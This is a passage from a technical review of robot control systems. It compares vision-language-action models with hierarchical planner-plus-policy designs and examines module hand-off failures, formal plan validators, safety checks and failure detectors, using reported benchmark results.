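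Driess and colleagues describe one way the damage can happen. Their action expert learns by a method called flow matching. For each demonstrated chunk of movement a, the training software mixes in random noise ω:

noisy chunk = τa + (1 − τ)ω

Here τ is a number between 0 and 1. The expert receives the noisy chunk and learns to predict the difference ω − a. To control a robot, it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted difference in small steps until a movement remains. τ0-VLA uses the same method and takes ten steps to produce 30 actions.

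When developers train everything together, the expert's errors also change the VLM, because the expert's predictions depend on the VLM's features. But the expert starts with random weights, so its early errors contain little useful information about how the VLM should change, and the changes can overwrite what the VLM already knew. Driess and colleagues present this as the presumed cause. In their example, a robot running π0, which was trained this way, ignores an instruction to put a spoon in a bin and picks up a piece of trash instead.

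When Driess and colleagues froze the VLM and trained only the expert, which kept all the VLM's knowledge intact, the robot's success rate was 0%. The VLM had never learned from robot data, so its features left out much of what the expert needed.

Their solution, knowledge insulation, gives the two parts different lessons. The total training error is

error = token error + α × ‖(ω − a) − f‖²

where f is the expert's prediction and α sets how much it counts. The second term changes only the expert, because the software blocks its effect on the VLM. The VLM learns about movement from the first term, which trains it to predict the same actions as tokens. This term also covers ordinary questions about images, which help the VLM keep its general knowledge. On a working robot, the expert produces the movements, so the robot avoids the slow process of generating tokens. π0, which also uses an expert,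 can update its movements about 10 times a second, compared with 1.3 times for VLAs that output tokens.

Driess and colleagues report that insulation made training faster and preserved more of the VLM's knowledge, and their robot put the spoon in the bin. Their method also shows that joint training is a matter of degree, since the expert uses the VLM's features but the expert's errors are never used to update the VLM.

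How much harm the action expert does without insulation is less clear. *ProGAL-VLA* (Darabi and Trivedi, 2026) lists results for LIBERO-Plus, which alters the instructions, cameras, lighting and other features of LIBERO's tasks. With altered instructions, π0 succeeded in 58.8% of trials and π0-FAST, which has the same VLM but no action expert, in 61.0%. If the expert had seriously damaged π0's understanding of language, the gap should have been larger. However, this test is lenient, because a policy can often complete a familiar task by recognising the scene and ignoring the instruction.

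Cai and colleagues insulate the VLM only during the first stage of training τ0-VLA's policy. They then remove the insulation and train the whole policy together, so that the VLM's features can adapt to control. This makes sense if the main danger comes from the expert's random starting weights, but they don't report what happens without either stage.

Robot-related training doesn't necessarily harm a VLM that outputs only text. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored about as well as comparable models on tests of general knowledge, science and coding, and better on questions about physical scenes. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned HiVLA's planner on 210,000 examples from their robot simulations, after which it named the correct next step 98.6% of the time. Their main results therefore come from a planner that also had narrow training, and those results don't show whether keeping the planner away from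 movement data preserved its general reasoning.

A single network can also keep its language skills if it learns by trial and error, as Tang and colleagues' reasoning model did. In their survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that robots struggle with new situations and long tasks partly because developers build perception, action and reasoning separately. They offer this as a direction for research and don't test it.

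### How much did the separate planners add?

Yang and colleagues compared HiVLA with StarVLA, a jointly trained VLA built on the same family of VLM as HiVLA's planner. They fine-tuned every system on the same simulated data, about 1,000 episodes per task, and tested them on nine tasks with 100 trials each. The hard tasks involve several steps or require spatial reasoning. H-RDT, the policy on which they built HiVLA's, runs without a planner or close-ups. The table gives success rates in per cent.

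| System | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarVLA, trained jointly | 58.8 | 36.6 | 46.4 |
| H-RDT, no planner | 90.5 | 54.6 | 70.6 |
| HiVLA with boxes but no step-by-step commands | 96.5 | 64.4 | 78.7 |
| Full HiVLA | 96.0 | 73.2 | 83.3 |

HiVLA's 37-point lead over StarVLA is limited evidence for separating planning from control, because H-RDT beats StarVLA by 24 points with no planner. About two thirds of the gap therefore comes with the policy. H-RDT had also trained on EgoDex, a data set of human hand movements, before Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it.

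The planner and close-ups together add 13 points to H-RDT, and the commands account for about 5 of them. As in *LADDER*, commands help only when a task has several parts. They added 9 points on the hard tasks and nothing on the easy ones. Much of the boxes' benefit seems to come from the sharper picture. When Yang and colleagues cut the close-ups from a low-resolution image, success fell from 83% to 75%, although the planner still chose the same kind of box.

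On a real robot, the difference between H-RDT and HiVLA was larger. H-RDT succeeded in 30 of 180 trials and HiVLA in 84. With three cups or three blocks on the table, H-RDT never moved the right one successfully in 60 trials, while HiVLA did so in 13. Both numbers are low, but they suggest that a planner helps most when the robot has to choose between similar objects and has few demonstrations to learn from. (Yang and colleagues collected only 360 on the real robot.)

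Cai and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running τ0-VLA's policy with and without its planner. Each version attempted four long household tasks ten times.

| Task | Policy alone | With planner |
|---|---|---|
| Clean a room | 4 | 5 |
| Prepare ingredients | 2 | 4 |
| Cook tomato and egg | 0 | 4 |
| Make milk tea | 5 | 5 |
| All | 11 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

Equally good systems would produce a gap this large about one time in six, so the overall result is only suggestive. More than half of the gain comes from the cooking task, where Cai and colleagues attribute it to the salting step. Salt hardly changes how the food looks, so a policy that receives only the current images can't detect whether it has already added any. It tended to salt the food twice or not at all, and either mistake counted as a failure. The planner keeps a written record of finished steps. This advantage comes more from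 memory than from separating planning and control, since a single network could keep such a record too.

The separate planner can also take longer over a difficult decision while the arm keeps moving. When τ0-VLA's planner assigns low probabilities to its own output, it proposes several possible next steps. An image model predicts what the head camera would show after each one, and another model scores the predicted images from clearly wrong to clearly correct. The system extends the most promising options by further steps before choosing one.

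In a task of sorting books by height, this search raised the share of correct next steps from 50% to 74% for starting arrangements not in the training data. On real robots, it raised the number of successes over three tasks from 16 to 23 out of 30. That difference could be due to chance, but successes rose in all three tasks. The search requires several additional models, and the gains level off as it gets longer.

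H-VLA shows how much an intermediate subgoal can add when the parts train together. Peng and colleagues removed its features one after another in three simulated settings, and the table shows the average success rate (%) at each stage.

| Version | Google robot, standard scenes | Google robot, altered scenes | WidowX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full H-VLA | 91 | 84 | 81 |
| Without mixed pretraining and two-stage training | 85 | 81 | 74 |
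| Also without camera-based coordinates | 68 | 59 | 68 |
| Also without key actions | 56 | 60 | 54 |

Key actions added 12 and 14 points in two settings but made no difference in the altered scenes, where a hierarchy might be expected to help most. Camera-based coordinates mattered more for the Google robot. They express every movement relative to the camera instead of the robot's base, so the same movement looks the same to the VLM on different robots. If the full system had been compared with an ordinary VLA, both gains would have appeared to come from the hierarchy.

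None of these experiments trains the same planner and policy jointly and separately on the same data. The τ0-VLA and H-VLA tests measure the value of subgoals by removing a planning component from a system. They do not show whether those subgoals should come from a separate model or from the same one.

### When a template can replace the planner

In ProGAL-VLA, most of the planner's work may not require a language model. The planner, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, turns an instruction such as "pick up the green mug" into a template, "grasp_green_mug". It runs once per episode, and again if the system can't match the template to an object. An object detector and a depth network list up to 16 objects with their positions and represent each object as a vector.

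An attention layer then compares the template with every object and gives each a weight. The policy receives the weighted sum

g = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where vᵢ is the vector for object i and the weights add up to 1. If nearly all the weight is on one mug, g is essentially that mug's vector. If the weight is spread over two mugs, the instruction is ambiguous and the robot can ask which one the person means. It did so for 81% of ambiguous instructions, compared with 9% for OpenVLA, the VLA on which Darabi and Trivedi built the policy. The policy never receives the instruction itself, so it can't act on the wording without first linking it to an object.

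ProGAL-VLA succeeded in 85.5% of LIBERO-Plus trials, compared with 79.6% for the best of the other policies and 17.3% for plain OpenVLA. Darabi and Trivedi report that most of the gains in robustness and in finding the right object remained when they replaced the planner's language model with a simple template extractor. They conclude that the planner mainly makes the wording more uniform. However, they give no figures for this version, and they also write in the same section that planning contributes materially to the results.

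Their breakdown of failures supports the more modest view of the planner. The figures are percentages of all episodes.

| System | Wrong object | Failed grasp | Planning failure | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 41.2 | 12.5 | 5.1 | 41.2 |
| ProGAL-VLA without training to match templates to objects | 22.4 | 14.1 | 4.8 | 58.7 |
| Full ProGAL-VLA | 6.3 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 82.1 |

Planning failures were already rare and hardly changed. Almost all the improvement came from choosing and grasping the right object more reliably, and the largest part of it depended on training the system to match templates to objects.

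A template works here because the instruction already names the action and the object. It wouldn't be enough for *LADDER*'s "everything except" instructions, where the objects to move depend on what is on the table.

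## What new failures appear between modules?

In arguing for decomposed systems, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assumed that a system rarely fails when all its submodules work. Robot skills can violate that assumption. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, ran π0.5 on ten short skills from LIBERO, such as opening a drawer or pushing a plate. The skills averaged 98.0% success when each started from its normal position, but only 14.2% when one started where another had ended.

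Here, a failure between modules is one in which each module would have worked correctly with the input its designers expected, or in which an earlier module made a mistake that a later one had no way to check for. The table lists six kinds.

| Failure | Example | In a single model |
|---|---|---|
| One skill ends where the next can't begin | An open drawer blocks the next movement | Has an equivalent |
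| Later modules accept an early error as fact | A mirror adds a second bed to the map | Keeps no such record, but can hide the error |
| The interface leaves out a detail | "The drawer is open" doesn't say which movements it blocks | Mostly avoids it |
| The map goes out of date | Someone moves a cup after the robot has mapped the room | Avoids it for objects in view |
| The decision comes too late | A can moves while the arm is reaching for it | Has an equivalent |
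| Modules work alone but not together | A new memory helps one planner and harms another | Mostly avoids it until its inputs change |

### One skill ends where the next can't begin

Szot, Clegg and colleagues (2021) named the "hand-off problem" in *Habitat 2.0*. In their simulator, a wheeled robot with one arm had to tidy five objects, move groceries between a fridge and the counters, or set a table with a bowl from a closed drawer and fruit from a closed fridge. They trained one network by trial and error to do whole tasks, but it almost never finished one. They also trained a separate network for each skill, such as navigating, opening or picking up objects, and had a perfect task planner call the skills in the right order. This system did much better, but its success rate fell with each additional step.

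Many of the robot's failures happened at the transitions. It stopped where its arm couldn't reach the object, opened a drawer only partway, or knocked away something it needed later.

The comparison probably overstates the hierarchy's advantage, because the hierarchical system was given the order of the steps while the single network had to work it out. The single network may also have needed more training. In *Galactic* (2023), a policy trained in Habitat 2.0 picked up the object about 80% of the time but never completed the rearrangement, and it was still improving after 200 million training steps. An end-to-end policy trained in Galactic's much faster simulator succeeded in 26.4% of episodes when tested in Habitat 2.0.

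In *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement*, Gu, Chaplot and colleagues (2022) reduced the hand-off problem on the same three household tasks. They penalised the navigation skill for collisions and rewarded it for reaching any suitable position near the object instead of one chosen point. They also let the robot move its base while using its arm. The table shows average success rates in per cent.

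| System | Familiar layouts, objects rearranged | New layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Separate skills, fixed base | 57.4 | 31.1 |
| With a collision penalty | 65.2 | 44.6 |
| Also with a moving base | 67.9 | 49.2 |
| Also with any suitable stopping point | 71.2 | 55.0 |

In new layouts, the collision penalty accounts for more than half of the 24-point gain. For example, a robot that avoids collisions is less likely to shut the fridge by accident before putting food in it. The moving base helps when navigation ends in a poor position. In one episode, the robot stopped between two drawers, and the fixed-base skill opened the wrong one, while the moving-base skill opened the one that held the bowl.

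Training a skill on a wider range of starting positions isn't enough if the robot can't succeed from many of them. When Gu and colleagues did this with the fixed-base skills, success at picking up objects in the tidying task fell from 95% to 45%.

The original system had weaknesses besides its hand-offs. Its success rates were close to zero, and Gu and colleagues raised them to 57.4% with better rewards, better training and corrected scenes before making any of the changes in the table.

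### Why an open drawer stops a VLA

Zhang and colleagues found out why π0.5 failed so often after a hand-off. They tested 64 ordered pairs of skills ten times each, then repeated the same hand-offs, changing one thing at a time.

| Change before the second skill | Success of the second skill |
|---|---|
| None | 14.2% |
| Arm returned to its starting position | 82.8% |
| Arm returned, and moved objects hidden from the cameras | 84.5% |
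| Arm returned, and moved objects put back | 92.8% |

About four fifths of the loss came from the arm's position, which is easy to correct. Most of the rest came from objects that the first skill had moved. For example, after π0.5 opened the middle drawer, it failed in all ten attempts to push a plate because the arm hit the drawer, even though the arm had been returned to its starting position. Hiding the drawer from the cameras made no difference, but all ten attempts succeeded when the drawer was closed. π0.5 was apparently repeating its usual movement whether or not the drawer was visible.

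The same open drawer left three of the nine other skills almost unaffected, because their movements didn't pass through it. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured each skill's "envelope", the space it normally uses. They divided the workspace into 1 cm cubes and calculated for each cube x

E(x) = successful runs in which the robot or its load entered x ÷ all successful runs

The software treats the next skill as blocked if an object left behind occupies a cube where E(x) is at least 0.05. A short program then closes the drawer or moves the object out of the way. This raised success from 82.8% to 92.3%, almost as much as having the simulator put everything back. Telling π0.5 to close the drawer worked only once in 280 attempts.

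On tasks with three or four skills, a language-model agent completed 84.0% without the envelopes and 91.4% with them. These tests were all in simulation, where depth images are cleaner than on a real robot. Closing a drawer also works only if the task allows it. If the drawer must be open at the end, the planner must open it last or reopen it.

Other remedies change the skills or the movement between them. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) saves the states where one skill finishes and trains the next skill from them. *SkillWeave* (2026) moves the robot towards positions where demonstrations of the next skill began. *AtomBridge* (2026) adds a connecting movement without retraining the VLA. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) proposes checking both that the last skill finished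 and that the next one can start. According to *LodeStar* (2025), many earlier remedies needed extensive practice, annotated demonstrations or a lot of computing power.

A single model has an equivalent problem. *Long-VLA* (2025) shows that VLAs do worse on individual tasks when they perform them one after another, even after the researchers remove the direct effect of earlier failures. Demonstrations of a whole task teach a model the transitions they contain, but in the LiLo-VLA tests, π0.5 failed every time the order was new. Collecting demonstrations of every order is impractical, since ten skills can form 5,040 sequences of four different skills.

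### An early error becomes a fact

Modules often pass on a best guess without any measure of its uncertainty. In the navigation trials by Gervet and colleagues, a mirror added a second bed to one robot's map. A planner that receives only the map cannot distinguish this reflection from a real bed. Later steps can go wrong in the same way when a verifier accepts something it should reject, the system moves to the next subgoal too early, or a mesh is badly shaped.

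*OPEx* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measured how much each part of a pipeline limited its success at household tasks in the ALFRED simulator. Vision networks estimated depth and labelled objects, and software combined the results into a top-down map. GPT-4 split the instruction into subtasks and chose skills to carry them out, while a smaller language model summarised the scene as text. If the vision network labelled part of a wall as a fridge, the robot could drive to the wall.

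| Version | Success in unfamiliar rooms |
|---|---|
| Standard system | 35.9% |
| Stronger vision networks | 40.8% |
| Perfect depth and labels | 59.4% |
| No separate planner | 30.6% |
| No text summary of the scene | 37.8% |

Perception was the largest limit measured. The 24-point gain from perfect perception comes from correcting both objects that the vision networks missed and wrong labels that later modules accepted, so it doesn't isolate the failure between modules. These figures are also from 2024, and general models have since become much better at finding objects.

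Combining several views can prevent some errors from spreading. If each view gives the right label 70% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five views is right 84% of the time. But a mirror may cause the same error in every view, and then voting doesn't help. Shi and colleagues used a map based on a similar vote. Removing it lowered the share of goals the robot achieved from 48.6% to 45.4%, but left the success rate for whole tasks about the same.

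Habitat 2.0 also shows how a pipeline can depend on the output of its earlier modules. Szot and colleagues compared a learned network with a classical sense-plan-act pipeline, which built a 3D model from depth images and searched for a collision-free path. The table gives success rates in per cent for picking up one object.

| Test | Learned network | Pipeline | Pipeline with perfect geometry and control |
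|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 91.7 | 70.2 | 77.0 |
| New room layouts | 86.3 | 72.7 | 80.0 |
| New objects | 74.7 | 72.7 | 79.2 |
| New furniture | 52.7 | 60.3 | 60.7 |

The pipeline's success rate varied much less than the learned network's and was higher on new furniture, so these figures don't support Szot and colleagues' conclusion that the pipeline was more brittle.

The pipeline was brittle when it had to work with other modules. In the tidying task, it beat the learned skills when navigation was perfect. With learned navigation it did worse than they did, because the robot often stopped where its cameras had a poor view of the object and the obstacles. The pipeline also struggled in the crowded fridge, where failures to find a suitable arm position and planning timeouts were each three times as common as in the tidying task.

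If a network that acts directly from images mistakes another object for a bed, it has no map in which to store the error, and the next image may correct it. If it doesn't, the error may be hard to notice because it exists only in the network's internal features. A model such as π0.5 can also generate a wrong subgoal phrase and then follow it as if it were correct.

### The interface leaves out a detail

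Information can also be lost between a policy and the planner above it. When π0.5 opens a drawer, the planner can record that the drawer is open, but that record doesn't show which skills the open drawer will block, because that depends on how π0.5 usually moves.

Zhang and colleagues asked three VLMs to predict whether the next skill would succeed across 429 hand-offs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best VLM scored 0.79 and the envelopes scored 0.90. The VLM predicted failure for nearly every skill that followed an open drawer, including those that succeeded. A better image wouldn't fix this, because it wouldn't show the path the policy is about to take.

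Summarising information between modules doesn't necessarily help. In OPEx, success rose slightly when Shi and colleagues removed the language model that summarised the scene. GPT-4 could apparently handle the unsummarised information.

A single network mostly avoids this problem because its parts don't depend on a short message to share information. It may still fail to use a detail it receives. For example, π0.5's arm hit an open drawer that its cameras had shown.

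### The map goes out of date

In the household tasks used by Gu and colleagues, each skill receives the object's original coordinates. Opening a drawer moves the bowl inside it, so the next skill receives the bowl's old coordinates and has to correct for the change using its camera input.

Larger maps go out of date because they take time to build. Cho, Ahn and colleagues (2025) report in *BINDER* that building a detailed 3D map with labelled objects can take from tens of seconds to minutes. Many robots therefore update the map only when they reach a destination or finish an action, so a robot looking for a banana can drive past it between updates.

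BINDER adds a small video model that processes the camera stream while the robot moves. The video model can let the current action continue, adjust it, or trigger the main planner, GPT-5, to update the map and replan. When the video model recognises a useful object, the software adds the object's position to a list without rebuilding the whole map.

Cho and colleagues tested this on a real robot in an office. People moved objects as the robot approached them and moved the destinations while it was carrying something. DynaMem, the strongest of the other systems, updates its map only at intervals. Each system had 40 trials per row.

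| Objects to deliver | DynaMem | BINDER |
|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | 93% |
| Two | 43% | 78% |
| Three | 15% | 63% |

BINDER also has a different planner, so fresher information doesn't explain the whole gap. In a separate test with three objects, Cho and colleagues removed parts of BINDER and ran each version ten times. The full system succeeded eight times, compared with four without the video model, six without GPT-5's planning, and three without either. Ten trials are too few to measure the size of each effect, but the video model seems to matter at least as much as the planner.

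BINDER was also faster with three objects, averaging 22 minutes per successful trial compared with DynaMem's 34. Its routes were 28% shorter, which probably explains much of the difference. But DynaMem's average comes from only about six successful trials. The tests also suit BINDER because something moved in every trial, and a continuous monitor would be less useful in a room where everything stays in place.

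A single model that works from current images has no old map to mislead it, but it may have no record of objects out of view. Cho and colleagues argue that the lack of an explicit memory makes it harder for VLAs to recover from failures and adapt to changes. Adding a memory would help, but the memory could also go out of date.

### The decision comes too late

A correct decision can be wrong by the time the robot carries it out. If an object moves at a steady speed, its position error is

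error = speed × delay

Suppose a can rolls at 5 cm a second and the gripper can be off by at most 2 cm. The robot then has 0.4 seconds to take an image, compute a movement and close the gripper. BINDER's video model works on one-second clips and takes about half a second to process each one, so its output can describe something that happened 1.5 seconds earlier. In that time, the can would have moved 7.5 cm.

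That is too slow to follow a rolling can, but fast enough if the can moves once and then stops. In one BINDER trial, a soda can shifted while the arm was reaching for it. The video model detected the change, and the robot adjusted its grasp and picked up the can. A pipeline that carried out its original grasp without looking again would probably have missed.

In a tabletop test, adding the video model raised BINDER's successes from 16 to 23 out of 30 and lengthened the average trial by five seconds. The increase in successes could be due to chance. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of delay, because the version without the video model lacked both its corrections and its speed.

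The effect of a delay depends on what one module sends to the next. An instruction like "Pick up the carrot" can stay correct for a minute, but the carrot's coordinates become wrong as soon as the carrot moves. This is why τ0-VLA, whose planner sends only text, can tolerate slow planning.

Checking whether a model call is necessary can reduce the delay. Zhang and colleagues let the robot start the next skill without calling a language model whenever the envelope was clear, as it was in 88% of transitions. Successful runs were 5.6 times as fast as with an agent that used a VLM to judge the scene. The speedup doesn't show how many failures the delays had caused.

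Single models have delays too. When π0.5-DROID carries out an action chunk, the last action relies on an image that is about a second old.

### Modules that work alone but not together

*AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different modules combine. Perception, memory, reasoning, reflection and action each had a standard interface, so the researchers could replace one module without changing the others. In the reflection module, a model criticises and revises its decisions. The four simulated environments involved city deliveries, household tasks, navigation on a grid, and searching rooms for objects. The agents chose commands such as "move forward" or "pick up the order" and didn't control individual motors.

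The delivery environment, DeliveryBench, measures hourly profit. ReAct, a method that alternates between reasoning and acting, earned $8.54 an hour with GPT-5 mini and a simple memory of recent events. Replacing that memory with MemoryBank, which stores past events along with summaries and general lessons, raised the profit to $30.67. Chain-of-thought reasoning, which writes out intermediate steps before choosing an action, gained less consistently from better memories.

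The GPT-5 mini figures are uncertain because a separate table in the paper gives different profits for the same two ReAct combinations, $12.64 and $7.49, with MemoryBank lowering the profit. But all twelve profits in that table are identical to those of another model, Qwen3.5-9B, which suggests a copying error.

The results for two sizes of Qwen3.5 show how much the best combination can vary. These are average hourly profits in dollars.

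| Reasoning method | 27B, simple memory | 27B, MemoryBank | 9B, simple memory | 9B, MemoryBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 18.57 | 34.70 | 12.64 | 7.49 |
| Chain of thought | 25.62 | 41.71 | 12.62 | 19.48 |
| Plan, then act | 19.42 | 34.73 | 20.91 | 15.69 |
| Debate between several agents | 26.38 | 33.99 | 23.98 | 26.94 |

MemoryBank helped every method with the larger model but hurt two of the four with the smaller 9B model, so Chen and colleagues' description of it as the safest default for long tasks doesn't hold for the 9B model. Reflection also had mixed effects. With the 9B model, debate and MemoryBank, one reflection method cut profit from $26.94 to $12.18, while another raised it to $31.04. Profits can vary a lot between runs, so small differences may be due to chance. The other environments had only seven to ten tasks each, too few to rank the combinations reliably.

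An agent's memory can contain the right information and still not help, as one delivery shows. The agent accepted an order with 17 minutes to spare, then spent time charging its scooter and moving elsewhere. With four minutes left, it calculated that it could reach the restaurant in 3.7 minutes and set off. It ignored the 3.9-minute ride from the restaurant to the customer, so the delivery was bound to be late. Its memory had filled the prompt with near-copies of earlier instructions and maps. Chen and colleagues think this crowded out the full calculation, though one episode isn't enough to prove it.

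A poor combination of planner and VLA can still outperform the VLA alone. Hu and colleagues compared a VLA alone with the same VLA under two different planners. The simpler planner had no memory, received unprocessed observations and switched commands on a timer. The better one had a memory, reasoned before answering, received a description of what the gripper was touching and switched commands when it detected success. Over five trials, the VLA correctly placed 3 of 15 fruits alone, 9 with the simpler planner and 12 with the better one.

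Training can make a model work better with a particular kind of module. Chen and colleagues trained two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model on DeliveryBench by trial and error, one on ordinary observations and one with a summary of its own history every eight actions. They then added memory modules that neither version had used in training. The table shows hourly profit with ReAct.

| Memory added | No extra training | Trained without summaries | Trained with summaries |
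|---|---|---|---|
| Simple memory | 0.00 | 5.62 | 5.83 |
| MemoryBank | 2.90 | 4.03 | 7.07 |
| OpenClaw | 3.36 | 4.79 | 6.57 |
| DynamicCheatsheet | −2.89 | 5.02 | 8.27 |

The two trained versions earned about the same with the simple memory. The more structured memories lowered profit for the version trained without summaries and raised it for the version trained with them. The differences are consistent but only a few dollars. Training with summaries seems to have prepared the model for other memories that condense its history. Chen and colleagues didn't test training with these exact memories, but they conclude that developers should train a policy together with the modules it will use.

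A single network mostly avoids such mismatches because its parts adapt to one another during training. But it can develop the same problem if someone later changes its inputs. The model trained without summaries, for example, was a single network, and it did worse when the new memories changed its input text.

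## Do modules make faults easier to find, prevent and repair?

In their table of the usual claims, Liang and colleagues rate hierarchical systems high on interpretability and end-to-end systems low. Engineers who can see inside a system might be able to identify which part failed, block a bad action before the robot carries it out, or replace one part without harming the rest. A design can make one of these easy and another hard.

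### Seventeen failures in OntoPlan

*ONTOPLAN* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans household tasks in buildings with up to 1,269 objects. Agents running on GPT-4o interpret the instruction, look up the relevant objects and rooms with a scene-query tool, and write a goal and any constraints. A conventional planner, Fast Downward, then searches for a sequence of actions. For example, if someone wants every door open except the one to the home office, the constraint is that the office door stays closed throughout.

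OntoPlan completed 133 of 150 general tasks (89%), compared with 27% for SayPlan, in which a language model generates the actions itself. Because OntoPlan records each stage, Nam and colleagues could compare the goals it generated with the correct ones and classify its 17 failures.

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong object or place | 13 |
| Part of the goal left out | 2 |
| Constraint left out | 1 |
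| No valid goal written | 1 |

In one task, for example, the system interpreted "the study" as a bedroom instead of the home office. None of the 149 plans it returned violated an action's preconditions, so the errors came from how it interpreted the instruction and the scene. The record shows where the mistake happened but not why GPT-4o chose the bedroom, because the language model inside the module is as opaque as any other large network.

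Replacing the planning stage with one language-model call that wrote all the actions cut successes from 133 to 47, a drop of 57 percentage points. This change also removed the ordered subgoals and the chance to replan after a failed search, so the drop measures the effect of the whole planning stage, not just Fast Downward. Removing the scene-query tool and giving the model a full description of the building left 130 successes, not clearly different from 133. But in the largest buildings, the version without the tool used 3.7 times as many tokens, so the tool mainly reduces token use.

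### What a formal planner guarantees

In a formal planner's model, every action has preconditions and effects. Starting from a state s₀, the actions a₁, …, a_T produce the states s₁, …, s_T. The plan is valid if

pre(aₜ) holds in sₜ₋₁ for every t, and the goal holds in s_T

Fast Downward returns only plans that meet this condition. If the model lists a cupboard as closed, any plan for taking a bowl out of it will include opening it first.

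The guarantee applies only to the planner's model of the world, so a plan can still fail if the cupboard is actually open, the gripper drops the bowl, or the person wanted a different bowl. OntoPlan's perfect record is little evidence of how it would perform in such cases, because its starting facts came from the benchmark's own annotations and Nam and colleagues tested each plan in a symbolic simulation, without a camera or gripper.

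DELTA, the other system in the comparison, uses the same planner but has a language model write the problem, including the starting facts. It returned 66 plans, but only 25 could be carried out in the actual scene. The other 41 were presumably valid for the problem the language model had written. DELTA completed 13% of the tasks, so adding a formal planner isn't enough if its inputs are wrong.

A planner also can't enforce a rule that is missing from its model. In a block-stacking task in *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), one move had to come before another, and a classical solver's plan broke that rule. When the researchers ran a sequence with the same mistake on a real arm, the blocks collided. Fast Downward doesn't support rules that apply throughout a plan, so OntoPlan adds a flag that any rule-breaking action would set, and requires the flag to stay unset. This works only if the language model writes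 the rule down, and in one of the 17 failures it left out an instruction to avoid a corridor.

### Checks between the planner and the robot

Software can check a named action, such as "pick up the potato", before the robot moves. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes validators, which reject a bad plan before use, and filters, which change an action as the robot carries it out. A sound validator stops invalid plans no matter how often the language model produces them, but a filter blocks only the violations that its own model can predict.

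*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) checks plans with a validator built from about 250 lines of rules. If a plan calls for picking up a potato before opening the fridge, the validator rejects that step and gives the reason, and the language model rewrites only the rest of that subgoal. Checking a plan takes 0.008 milliseconds.

With the validator, the simulator accepted a larger share of steps, by up to 11 percentage points for a planner with no other checks and by 2 points for SAGE's own planner, which already checks its plans. This measure can overstate the benefit, because blocking a bad step raises the share even if the robot never finishes the task. On the standard set of tasks, SAGE's plans were no more complete than those of strong competitors. Its advantage in repairs was clearer. When Bui and colleagues injected failures partway through tasks, every method recovered, but replanning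 the whole task took 2.4 to 3.3 times as many model calls as SAGE's local repairs.

A planner that knows the rules still needs a check that enforces them. In *Physical Agentic AI* (2026), which describes a simulated drone and rover, an enforced check blocked all eight injected faults without blocking any valid actions. Planners that knew the robots equally well but had no enforcement blocked none of the eight and sent 23% of the faulty steps to the robots. Because there were only eight faults, the Wilson interval for the enforced check's block rate is wide, from 68% to 100%.

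Checks for harmful commands make more mistakes, both approving unsafe commands and holding back safe ones. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), constraint-based checks approved 26% to 39% of unsafe commands. Checks based on language models approved none, but held back too many safe commands to be practical. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measures how much false alarms disrupt safe tasks.

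| Check | False alarms | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 61.9% |
| Llama Guard, at the perception stage | 2.7% | 59.2% |
| EMBGuard, at the planning stage | 26.8% | 45.2% |
| EMBGuard, at the planning stage, with camera image | 18.1% | 50.7% |

Adding the camera image reduced false alarms but also made the check less effective against real attacks. Some checks are also slow, such as RoboGuard, which made tasks take 15 times as long.

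RoboGuard has a language model write a formal safety specification and then enforces it. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) traced every harmful plan that passed RoboGuard to an error in that specification. A formal check, like a formal planner, can therefore fail when its input is wrong.

These checks work best on systems with named actions. A VLA outputs movements, so a filter can limit the robot's speed or keep it away from obstacles, but there is no named action to compare with a rule about the fridge. Placing a planner above the VLA solves only part of the problem, because a check of the command "pick up the cup" does not cover how the arm will move.

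### Detecting failure inside a VLA

A single network has no module outputs to inspect, but its internal features can show that a run is going wrong. In *SAFE* (2025), a small network takes features from a VLA's last layer and outputs a failure score at each step. It learns from recordings of successful and failed runs and adds less than a millisecond per step.

The researchers tested SAFE and other failure detectors by measuring how often each gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one. Guessing would give 50%. The better version of SAFE averaged 78% on simulated tasks it hadn't trained on, but no detector they tested exceeded 64% on new tasks with a real arm. They suspect that the real failures were too varied to form a common pattern.

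SAFE sets its alarm threshold with conformal prediction, the method CLASH uses to list plausible waypoints. The method calculates the threshold from the scores of successful runs, and guarantees that at most a chosen share of future successful runs will trigger false alarms, provided the new runs resemble the old ones. On new tasks, the false-alarm rate exceeded the chosen limit in three of the five test settings.

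The detector in *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) does not need recorded failures. It measures how far the VLA's features are from those in its training data. It also compares overlapping action chunks, since a policy that plans to go left and then immediately plans to go right is probably failing. Results on real robots varied widely. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the detector scored 1.00 for one VLA on a kitchen task and 0.63 for π0.5 on a task with cups.

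*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VLA-TuG, a detector trained only on the part of each failed run before the failure, because an alarm is most useful before the mistake happens. The main measure is the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Raising alarms at random at the start of each run would score 20%.

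| Tasks absent from the detector's training | SAFE (LSTM version) | VLA-TuG |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 with π0.5 | 34.9% | 47.9% |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 40.4% | 40.2% |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| Real robot | 25.1% | 25.8% |

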